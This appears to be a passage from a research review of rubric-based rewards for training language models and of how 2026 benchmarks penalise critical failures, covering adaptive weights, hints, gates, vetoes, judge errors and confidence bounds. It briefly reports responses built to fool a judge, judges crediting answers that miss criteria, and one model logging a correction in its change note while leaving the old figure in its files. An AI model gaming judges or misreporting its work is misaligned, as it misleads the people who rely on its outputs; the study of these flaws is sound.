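After each stage of training, a separate grading pass measures how often answers fail the criteria in each group. The program then adds 0.1 × (group failure rate − average failure rate) to the logarithm of the group's weight. If answers fail a must-have group 80% of the time and the average is 50%, the weight rises from 6 to 6.18. No weight can move more than a factor of 1.2 from its base, so a nice-to-have criterion can reach at most 4.8 and a must-have criterion can't fall below 5.

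These limits protect a must-have criterion against any single nice-to-have criterion, but not against several. If the referral in the fever rubric were a must-have and the other four criteria were nice to have, the referral's weight could be at most 7.2, and each of the others would weigh at least 3.33. Answer A, which omits the referral, would still beat answer B, because the three easy criteria that only A meets would together be worth at least 10 points.

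Fan and Yoon also address judges' tendency to credit answers that don't meet a criterion. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If a judge is this lenient on a critical criterion, the criterion looks saturated and an adaptive scheme lowers its weight instead of raising it. MetaRubric has the judge score separately whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and counts only the lowest of the three scores. It also rewrites vague criteria during training.

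With the full method, Qwen3-8B answered 76.8% of questions correctly on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, compared with 70.0% after ordinary GRPO training. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench conversations, its accuracy score was 10.3 instead of 7.2. Some of this advantage disappears against stronger training algorithms. DAPO reached 76.6% on PubMedQA, and Dr. GRPO scored slightly higher than MetaRubric on HealthBench-Hard with Qwen3-4B.

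Adaptive weights explain only part of the gain. Freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points. The wording mattered more than the weights on that benchmark, but less on questions about dental X-rays. Each result comes from a single training run.

Retraining Qwen3-4B from the beginning with the final rubric gave a HealthBench-Hard score of 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Like the Focal Reward result for frozen weights, this suggests that weights suited to one stage of training are of little use at another.

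### Criteria that every answer fails or meets

Changing the weights doesn't help when every sampled answer fails a yes/no criterion. The model first has to produce an answer that passes. Sampling more answers is a slow way to get one. When *RuACT* sampled 64 more answers per question from an untrained Qwen3-4B, at least one met the criterion in only 21% of the cases where the first eight had all failed. Stating the criterion in the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.1% to 91.3% on a sample of 100 such cases, so the model could usually meet these criteria but rarely did so unless the prompt stated them.

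During training, RuACT takes the criteria that every ordinary answer failed and adds those with the largest weights, three at most, to the prompt as a hint. It then samples a new answer. If this answer scores higher than all the ordinary ones, RuACT trains the model to choose words without the hint more as it would with the hint.

When every answer meets a criterion, RuACT has a language model write narrower versions and keeps up to three that distinguish between the current answers. For instance, "explains how to take the baby's temperature" could become "names a suitable thermometer" and "says when to measure again". The new criteria share half the original's weight. Focal Reward instead reduces the weight of saturated criteria.

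Over four medical and science benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.5 with GRPO, 57.3 with adaptive reweighting and 59.1 with RuACT. Of the criteria that the untrained model had always failed, 42.9% were met by at least one of eight unhinted answers after RuACT training, compared with 35.0% after GRPO. This shows that the model can sometimes meet these criteria, but not that it does so reliably. Splitting saturated criteria also gives easy subjects renewed influence on the reward, which could again obscure a rare referral.

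*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) chooses the hints by multiplying each criterion's weight by the number of answers that fail it, so both importance and difficulty affect the choice. If all 16 answers to the fever question omit the referral, its priority is 10 × 16 = 160. If eight omit advice on fluids, that criterion gets 5 × 8 = 40, and a criterion that every answer meets gets 0. The program adds the criteria with the highest priority to the prompt, samples new answers, and keeps those that score higher in total than the average unhinted answer. It then trains the model to write these answers without the hint, and stops giving hints once they bring little further benefit. The average score over eight benchmarks was higher than with ordinary rubric-based training, by 1.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

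Both RuACT and RISE-RL use the total score to decide whether a hinted answer is good enough to learn from. An answer that ignores the hint about the referral but improves on several easy criteria could therefore pass. Requiring the answer to meet the hinted criterion as well would prevent this.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups criteria that test the same ability on different questions, so that its hints can target abilities that are weak across the training set.

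### A gate for essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion in its rubrics is either essential or additional, has a weight from 1 to 3, and receives a score from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score below 1. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of all the criteria's scores. The table applies this rule to answers with three essential criteria.

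| Scores on the essential criteria | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Weighted sum |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Weighted sum |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

A separate rule also sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages.

The gate is less strict than it looks, because the program rescales the scores within each group before applying it. Suppose the threshold for rescaling is 0.5 and three answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on an essential criterion. All three are poor, so the program stretches the scores only as far as 0.5, giving 0, 0.17 and 0.5. The best answer now counts as partly successful and passes the gate if it does well enough on the other essential criteria. If the three answers score 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 instead, their scores become 0.5, 0.78 and 1, and the first two count as only partly successful despite their high original scores. Whether an answer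 passes therefore depends partly on the answers sampled with it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Their method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training that rewarded only a correct final answer. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are somewhat optimistic.

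Their ablations vary the judging but never remove the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. For criteria with a checkable answer, a model extracts the answer from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program then compares the extracted answer with that value. On responses that discussed a question but never gave a final answer, this procedure wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time. The rate was 15.1% without the program, and 15.7% when the model could see the correct value and the image. On responses designed to fool the judge, the corresponding rates were 18.0%, 21.2% and 22.4%. These errors matter for a gate because wrongly passing one essential criterion can release the whole reward. The trained judge got 95.0% of individual criteria right, but it made at least one mistake on about one response in eight.

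### When a gate removes the signal

If every answer in a group fails the gate, GRPO gets no training signal from that group, and this risk grows quickly with the number of gated criteria. If half the answers meet each critical criterion, independently of the others, and the program samples eight answers per question, the chance that all eight fail is about 0.4% with one criterion, 10% with two and 34% with three.

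| Number of gated criteria | Answers that pass all of them | Groups in which no answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 78% |

If exactly one answer in a group of eight passes the gate, GRPO's rescaling gives that answer +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, however well they meet the easy criteria. The gate therefore provides a strong training signal in groups like this one, but no signal in some other groups.

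A softer gate could multiply a failing answer's score by 0.1 instead of 0. But if all eight answers fail, their scores all shrink by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The model then gets the same training signal as from a plain sum, and in that group the signal reflects only the other criteria. This is useful if those criteria are worth learning anyway, but worse than no signal if the model meets them by adding material that makes the critical advice harder to find. Hints like those in RuACT and RISE-RL are meant to avoid the choice between this signal and none by producing at least one answer that passes.

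### Why vetoes lost and grouping won

The veto did clearly worse than fixed weights in the Focal Reward experiments, while grouped criteria beat a reweighted sum in the clinical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The two studies used different tests, gates and kinds of reweighting, so their results may not conflict.

The benchmarks in the Focal Reward experiments measure overall quality, whereas the clinical study also measured whether answers were appropriate. For Qwen3-8B, about two thirds of the veto's deficit against GPT-4o's weights comes from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, on which a model judges which of two answers is better. The deficit was 12.4 points on AlpacaEval, 3.2 on HealthBench and 1.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A veto might still have reduced critical failures, but none of these scores would show it. But the difference in measures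 can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because grouping also improved coverage in the clinical study, while the veto lowered the overall HealthBench score.

The gates also differed. The Focal Reward paper describes its veto only as a gate on hard rules, which include explicit instructions and format constraints that may not be critical. If breaking one rule voids the whole reward, many sets of answers could end up with no signal. In the clinical study, an answer that failed a gate lost only the weight of one group of criteria. Gating the whole rubric at once in that study left most sets of answers without a signal, though it didn't lower appropriateness.

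Neither study saw a benefit from adjusted weights that stayed fixed. The clinical study tripled the critical weights once, and Focal Reward tested a fixed version of its adjusted weights. Focal Reward's weights helped only when the program recalculated them for each group of answers, which the clinical study did not try. Focal Reward can also change the ratio between two weights far more than threefold, though it does so according to difficulty.

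The judging methods also differed, which may matter. For the clinical study's plain sum, the judge scored each criterion separately. Focal Reward's judge reads two answers and the whole rubric together, and many of the rubric's criteria concern general qualities such as coherence. Focal Reward's weighted sum may therefore already have some of the advantage that a single holistic score had in the clinical study.

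### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would train the same model on the same medical questions, with the same judge, and vary only the weights and the rule for combining scores. Physicians would first mark the critical criteria. The experiment would then compare three rules: a plain sum, a gate on each group of criteria, and a veto on the whole answer. It would combine each rule with four kinds of weights:

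- the original weights
- fixed weights that give each critical criterion more than all the non-critical ones together
- weights that follow headroom, as in Focal Reward
- weights that follow headroom only within severity classes, as in MetaRubric

Running each combination three times would take 36 training runs. The main result would be the share of answers that fail at least one critical criterion, as judged by physicians or by a model not used in training. The researchers would also record overall quality, answer length and the share of groups without a signal.

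Some of the rubrics should contain two extra criteria, one unimportant but hard to meet, such as an exact word count, and one critical but easy to meet, such as the ban on aspirin. If training with headroom weights improves the word count as much as the referral, or leads more answers to recommend aspirin, the weights are favouring difficulty at the expense of importance. Both effects should be smaller with weights that adapt only within severity classes.

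Repeating the veto runs with hints would test whether lost signal explains the veto's poor results. It does if hints produce more passing answers and the veto then performs as well as the group gate. If the veto still performs worse, voiding the whole reward for one failure is probably too severe. If the large fixed weights reduce critical failures as much as the group gate does, the clinical study's reweighting failed because tripling the weights was not enough.

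## How current benchmarks protect critical criteria

A strict gate can leave a model in training with nothing to learn from. Benchmarks only score finished systems, so their designers can penalize critical failures more severely.

Benchmarks have reason to protect critical criteria, because a good average can hide that none of the work is good enough. Suppose one system does eight of ten tasks perfectly and fails two completely, while a second scores 80% on every task but never meets an employer's standard. Both average 80%, but only the first produces work the employer can use.

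Four benchmarks published in 2026 deal with this problem in different ways.

### Fixed budgets and a separate pass rule

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, present MBABench-2.0, which asks AI agents to build financial models from scratch in 101 tasks. Finance experts wrote 129 criteria, sorted them into 12 categories and gave each category a fixed share of the score. Within a category, each criterion has a base weight of 12, 5, 2 or 1, depending on its importance:

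weight of a criterion = category's share × its base weight / sum of the base weights in the category

The three accuracy criteria carry 19% of the total weight, while the 36 formatting criteria carry 9.5%. Individual weights range from 0.08% for saving the file in the right format to 10.36% for correct final results. Under the base weights alone, correct final results would get less than 3%.

The fixed shares are meant to stop a category from gaining weight because someone wrote many detailed checks for it, which also removes one effect of splitting bias. A criterion can still lose weight when others are added to its own category. For example, a fourth accuracy criterion with a base weight of 5 would reduce the weight of correct results from 10.4% to 8.4%.

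Even with these budgets, a workbook with wrong results can score almost 90%. The unchanged input workbook scores about 50%, although the experts had already cut the base weights of nine criteria it largely meets. The leaderboard therefore uses a pass rate instead of the score. A workbook passes only if all its final answers are correct and it violates at most one "ultra important" criterion, two highly important ones, three important ones and two of the least important.

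Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 90.1 out of 100 at its highest reasoning setting, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. One task required a ten-year financial model with daily figures, and only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed, because it had fixed dates that users couldn't easily change and broke when important inputs changed substantially. The limit for ultra important criteria allowed either fault alone, but not both.

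### Fatal failures outside the sum

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test agents on 11 professional projects, including a company refinancing, an audit and a drug safety report. They argue that a project is valuable only if the whole package of files is coherent. In the final score, criteria have weights from 1 to 10, which are negative for faults. Fatal failures have a weight of zero, but a program checks for them separately, and a single one reduces the project's score to 0.

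The projects include easy criteria alongside critical ones. In one, new feedback corrected a planned payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The model GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in its change note but left the old amount in the schedule that feeds the calculations. In the audit project, all seven systems met the four criteria for responding to a reviewer's comments. Only four systems met the criterion for carrying the changes through to the affected files, and only one met the criterion for making them traceable across files.

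Two of the 77 project scores are zeros, apparently because of fatal failures, and one of them probably changed the ranking. Kimi K3 scored zero on the refinancing project and averaged 59.4, just behind Qwen 3.8 Max at 60.4. The other six systems scored between 28 and 42 on that project, and even a 28 would have raised Kimi's average to 62.0, ahead of Qwen. GLM 5.2 received the other zero, but it would probably have come sixth of seven anyway.

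The rule prevents compensation within a project, but the benchmark then averages the scores across projects. A system with a fatal failure in one project and perfect scores in the other ten would average 91. That may be acceptable for comparing systems, but success on the other projects doesn't help the client whose project failed.

### A penalty on the share of critical checks

In ProxyGenBench, a video generator receives a rough animation made of simple shapes, which fixes the layout, movement, camera work and order of events. The generator has to turn it into a finished video. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyGenBench*, use 12 criteria for keeping this structure, 12 for filling in missing detail and 8 for matching the text, images and sounds to the right characters and events. They treat all 12 structural criteria as critical, because even a realistic video fails its creator if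 it breaks the intended layout or order of events. The main score is

strict score = average of the three group scores × (critical checks passed / 12)²

An otherwise perfect video's score falls from 1 to 0.97 if it fails one check on missing detail, but to 0.82 if it fails one structural check, because a structural failure lowers both the average and the multiplier. A video that passes only half the structural checks loses at least three quarters of its score. This penalty is milder than a gate, but with only one critical check the formula would become a gate, since the multiplier could only be 0 or 1.

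To test whether the penalty changes the ranking, Tang and colleagues replaced the square with other powers. The five models tested without separate audio references kept the same order under the plain share (no penalty), its square and its cube. Among the four models tested with audio references, Wan-3.0 came third under the plain share, second under the square and first under the cube, but none of the differences between models in that group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

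The strict score also doesn't measure how often a video gets the whole structure right. Without audio references, Seedance-2.5 had the highest strict score but passed all 12 checks in only 14.0% of cases. Seedance-2.0 came fourth on the strict score but passed all 12 checks most often, in 17.4% of cases. The rate of passing all 12 checks is more useful to a film-maker who would discard any video with a structural mistake.

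### Penalties by severity

Document parsers turn scanned pages into text and tables that other software can use. Older quality measures average the differences across a page, so one wrong digit in a long financial table hardly affects the score. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first choose the penalty for each kind of error, then adjust the scoring program until it produces those penalties.

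| Severity | Example | Required fall in the score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A wrong amount | At least 10 |
| Major | A missing value | At least 5 |
| Minor | A typo that preserves the meaning | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | The same table in another format | 0 |

To test the program, the researchers take a correct transcription, make one change, such as turning $4,200 into $4,700, and check how far the score falls. In one round of testing, the program penalized a misplaced decimal point, which turned 35 into 3.5, too lightly. After a revision, this error lowered the score by at least 10 points on 98% of tables, up from 56%.

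In five of its six parts, ParseBench-2 scores a page as the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the content the parser recovered, and the other starts at 100 and falls with each error according to its severity. Recovering the rest of the page therefore can't make up for a serious error. On one page, a parser invented a table of percentages, and an older measure gave it 98.6, the same score as a parser that had made no such error. ParseBench-2 gave the output with the invented table 58.7 and the other 100.

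Doulcet and colleagues rate scoring methods by how well they follow the severity rules, with 100 for full agreement. For tables, the content measure alone got 50.0, and taking the lower of the two numbers raised the rating to 87.8. But this rating is itself a weighted sum, so a method that penalised every critical error too lightly and did everything else correctly would still get 50.

The required penalties also overlap, so a program could take off 25 points for a typo and 10 for a wrong amount without breaking the rules. Because 10 points is enough for a critical error, a page with a wrong amount can score 90.

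Difficult pages have a fixed share of the score, set at half for tables, a quarter for formatting and an eighth for forms. For tables, this reduces their weight, because difficult collections make up 71% of the pages and would count for more than half in a plain average. The fixed share keeps their weight the same when someone adds pages.

The evidence for the method has some weaknesses. The researchers tested the final scoring program on the same scenarios they had used to develop it. They work for LlamaIndex, whose own parser scored highest at 90.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.7. They have not yet tested whether the scores predict errors in the software that uses the transcriptions.

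### What one critical failure costs

The four designs differ greatly in how severely they treat one critical failure in otherwise perfect work.

| Benchmark | Failure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MBABench-2.0 | One wrong final answer | About 90%, but the task counts as failed |
| DeliverBench | One fatal failure | 0% |
| ProxyGenBench | One structural check failed | 82% |
| ParseBench-2 | One critical error on a page | 90% or lower |

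A milder penalty makes sense when the user can fix the failure. For example, a transcribed page with one wrong amount is still usable for someone who checks every amount by hand, but not for a company that feeds the page straight into its payment system.

These benchmarks give little evidence of how much the rules improve decisions. Only Tang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and recalculated the ranking. None of the four studies checked whether systems with higher scores cause fewer serious failures in real use. The designers also chose which failures were critical, and another user might choose differently. For example, ProxyGenBench treats camera framing as critical but not whether each character speaks with the right voice. Results for finished systems also don't show what developers would do if they trained models on these scores.

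### Mistakes by the judge

Gates compound a judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer meets five critical criteria, and the judge correctly passes it on each one 95% of the time, with independent errors. The answer clears all five gates only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, so the benchmark wrongly rejects about 23% of such answers. With ten gates, it would reject about 40%. To pass 95% of these answers through five gates, the judge would need to be about 99% accurate on each. The loss is smaller if the judge's errors tend to fall on the same answers.

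MBABench-2.0 tolerates some violations because its judge sometimes reports them wrongly. The judge did so for 1.82% of the criteria that a workbook met. At that rate, a perfect workbook judged on 109 criteria would pass only 14% of the time if no violations were allowed. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that it passes 94.6% of the time with the benchmark's tolerance.

But tolerance also lets real failures through. If an answer were allowed to fail one of the five gates in the earlier example, perfect answers would pass 98% of the time, but an answer that really failed one criterion would pass 81% of the time, even if the judge always noticed that failure. MBABench-2.0 avoids this for its most important criterion by having a program compare the final answers with the correct ones and allowing no exceptions.

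Another option is to ask the judge several times. Poeltl and colleagues ran their judge three times on each of 218 workbooks, each made to satisfy or violate one criterion. Single verdicts were right 98.2% of the time, and a majority of the three verdicts was right for 217 workbooks. However, the cases were unambiguous, and repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

Judges can also miss critical failures. For ProxyGenBench, people checked 1,320 of the judge's verdicts on structural criteria and agreed with 89.7% of them. Agreement was high because most of the criteria were met, and the judge wrongly reported a failure for only about 2% of those. The published figures imply that people found about 260 failures and that the judge missed about 113 of them, or 43%. The true share of videos with a fully correct structure is therefore probably lower than the benchmark's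 7% to 17%.

A judge that looks at the whole output doesn't necessarily weigh errors better. When Doulcet and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 compare pairs of transcriptions that both contained errors, it preferred the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. They used an existing prompt that didn't include their severity rules, so a more detailed prompt might have produced better results.

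### How many cases a gate needs

Even with a perfect judge, a short test can't show that critical failures are rare. Lonkar therefore proposes an acceptance rule that requires a minimum total score and, for each critical criterion, an upper confidence bound on the error rate that is below a limit set in advance. This bound is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the results.

When a test finds no errors, the bound is easy to calculate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

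upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. A single error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and keeping it below 1% with one error would take 473 cases. A bound of 0.1% requires about 2,995 cases without an error.

In the fever example, suppose a gate allows a system to omit the referral in at most 10% of conversations. A system that omits it in 5 of 100 test conversations would narrowly fail under Lonkar's rule, because the upper bound on its omission rate is 10.2%, even though the observed rate is only 5%. Under this rule, the developer must show that the system is safe enough, so a small test counts against the system.

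Current benchmarks are often too small to show that fatal failures are rare. If a system had no fatal failure in DeliverBench's 11 projects, and those projects were a random sample of similar work, its true rate of fatal failure could still be as high as 24%.

A benchmark with several gates needs even more cases. With five gates and a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be much higher than 5%. A simple remedy is to use 99% confidence for each gate, which raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 459. Related cases also provide less evidence than independent ones. If 300 conversations are ten close variations on each of 30 situations, and a system that handles one variation always handles the others, the test effectively contains only 30 cases and the bound is 9.5%.

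A system that fails the test might still handle some cases alone and pass the others to a person. Lonkar shows that human review is worthwhile when the chance that the system is right is below

1 − share of errors left after review − cost of review / cost of an error

If reviewers leave 3% of results wrong and each review costs $20, a result that could cause a $1,000 loss needs review when the system is less than 95% likely to be right. For a possible loss of $100, the threshold falls to 77%. A single confidence threshold for every criterion would therefore be too strict for the trivial ones or too lenient for the critical ones. Lonkar's paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many current systems would pass.

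### One serious fault in an examination

Examinations for people often use similar rules. A learner driver in Great Britain can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass the practical test, but one serious or dangerous fault means failure. In some clinical examinations, a candidate who does something dangerous to a simulated patient fails regardless of their total score.

The result can then depend heavily on luck. A driver who makes a serious fault on 30% of drives would get the same result in two independent tests only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A total drawn from many small observations usually varies less between attempts.

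A longer examination is also harder to pass. A candidate with a 2% chance of a dangerous error with each patient has an 18% chance of failing after 10 patients and a 33% chance after 20, though their average score would stay about the same. A benchmark that rejects any system with a critical failure also becomes stricter as test cases are added. A limit on the failure rate avoids this problem, and a longer test then estimates that rate more precisely.

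The strict rule may still be right for some failures. An examiner who sees a candidate drive through a red light has direct evidence of danger, and wrongly failing a safe driver usually does less harm than passing a dangerous one.

### Separate scores or a total

Designers could also report the separate scores without a total. Lonkar describes quality as a list of scores so that a strong result on one can't hide a weak result on another. In DeliverBench, every system scored highest on completeness, which averaged 75.8, while usability averaged 54.4. A client who sees both scores learns that the files usually contain what they asked for but are often hard to use.

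A part of ProxyGenBench based on unfinished studio animations shows how much a total can hide. The table gives the scores for 12 cases.

| Model | Structure | Missing detail | Matching | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-3.0 | 0.947 | 0.665 | 0.273 | 0.564 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 0.848 | 0.616 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| Kling-4.0 | 0.894 | 0.633 | 0.318 | 0.525 |
| Seedance-2.5 | 0.924 | 0.511 | 0.318 | 0.505 |
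| Seedance-2.0 | 0.962 | 0.477 | 0.182 | 0.498 |

The strict scores of MiniMax-H3 and Seedance-2.0 differ by only 0.04. But Seedance-2.0 is best at keeping the structure and worst at matching text, images and sounds to the right characters and events, while the reverse is true of MiniMax-H3. The better choice depends on which mistakes the user can correct.

The usual objection to publishing no total is that readers will combine the scores anyway, because a buyer can choose only one system and has to weigh its strengths and weaknesses. Many readers will probably average the columns, which gives each one the same weight. In the table, that would put MiniMax-H3 first with 0.65, ahead of Wan-3.0 with 0.63, and remove the extra weight that Tang and colleagues put on structure. Designers usually know more than their readers about which failures are serious, so leaving the weights to readers could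 make the decision worse.

Designers can publish a total without hiding critical failures by putting the critical failure rate and its upper bound in the first column and leaving the total blank for any system above the limit. Readers could still average the remaining columns, but they would first see which systems had failed. ParseBench-2 also lists errors separately from penalties, so a company that considers a wrong amount worse than the designers do can change the penalty and recalculate the scores without rerunning the parsers.
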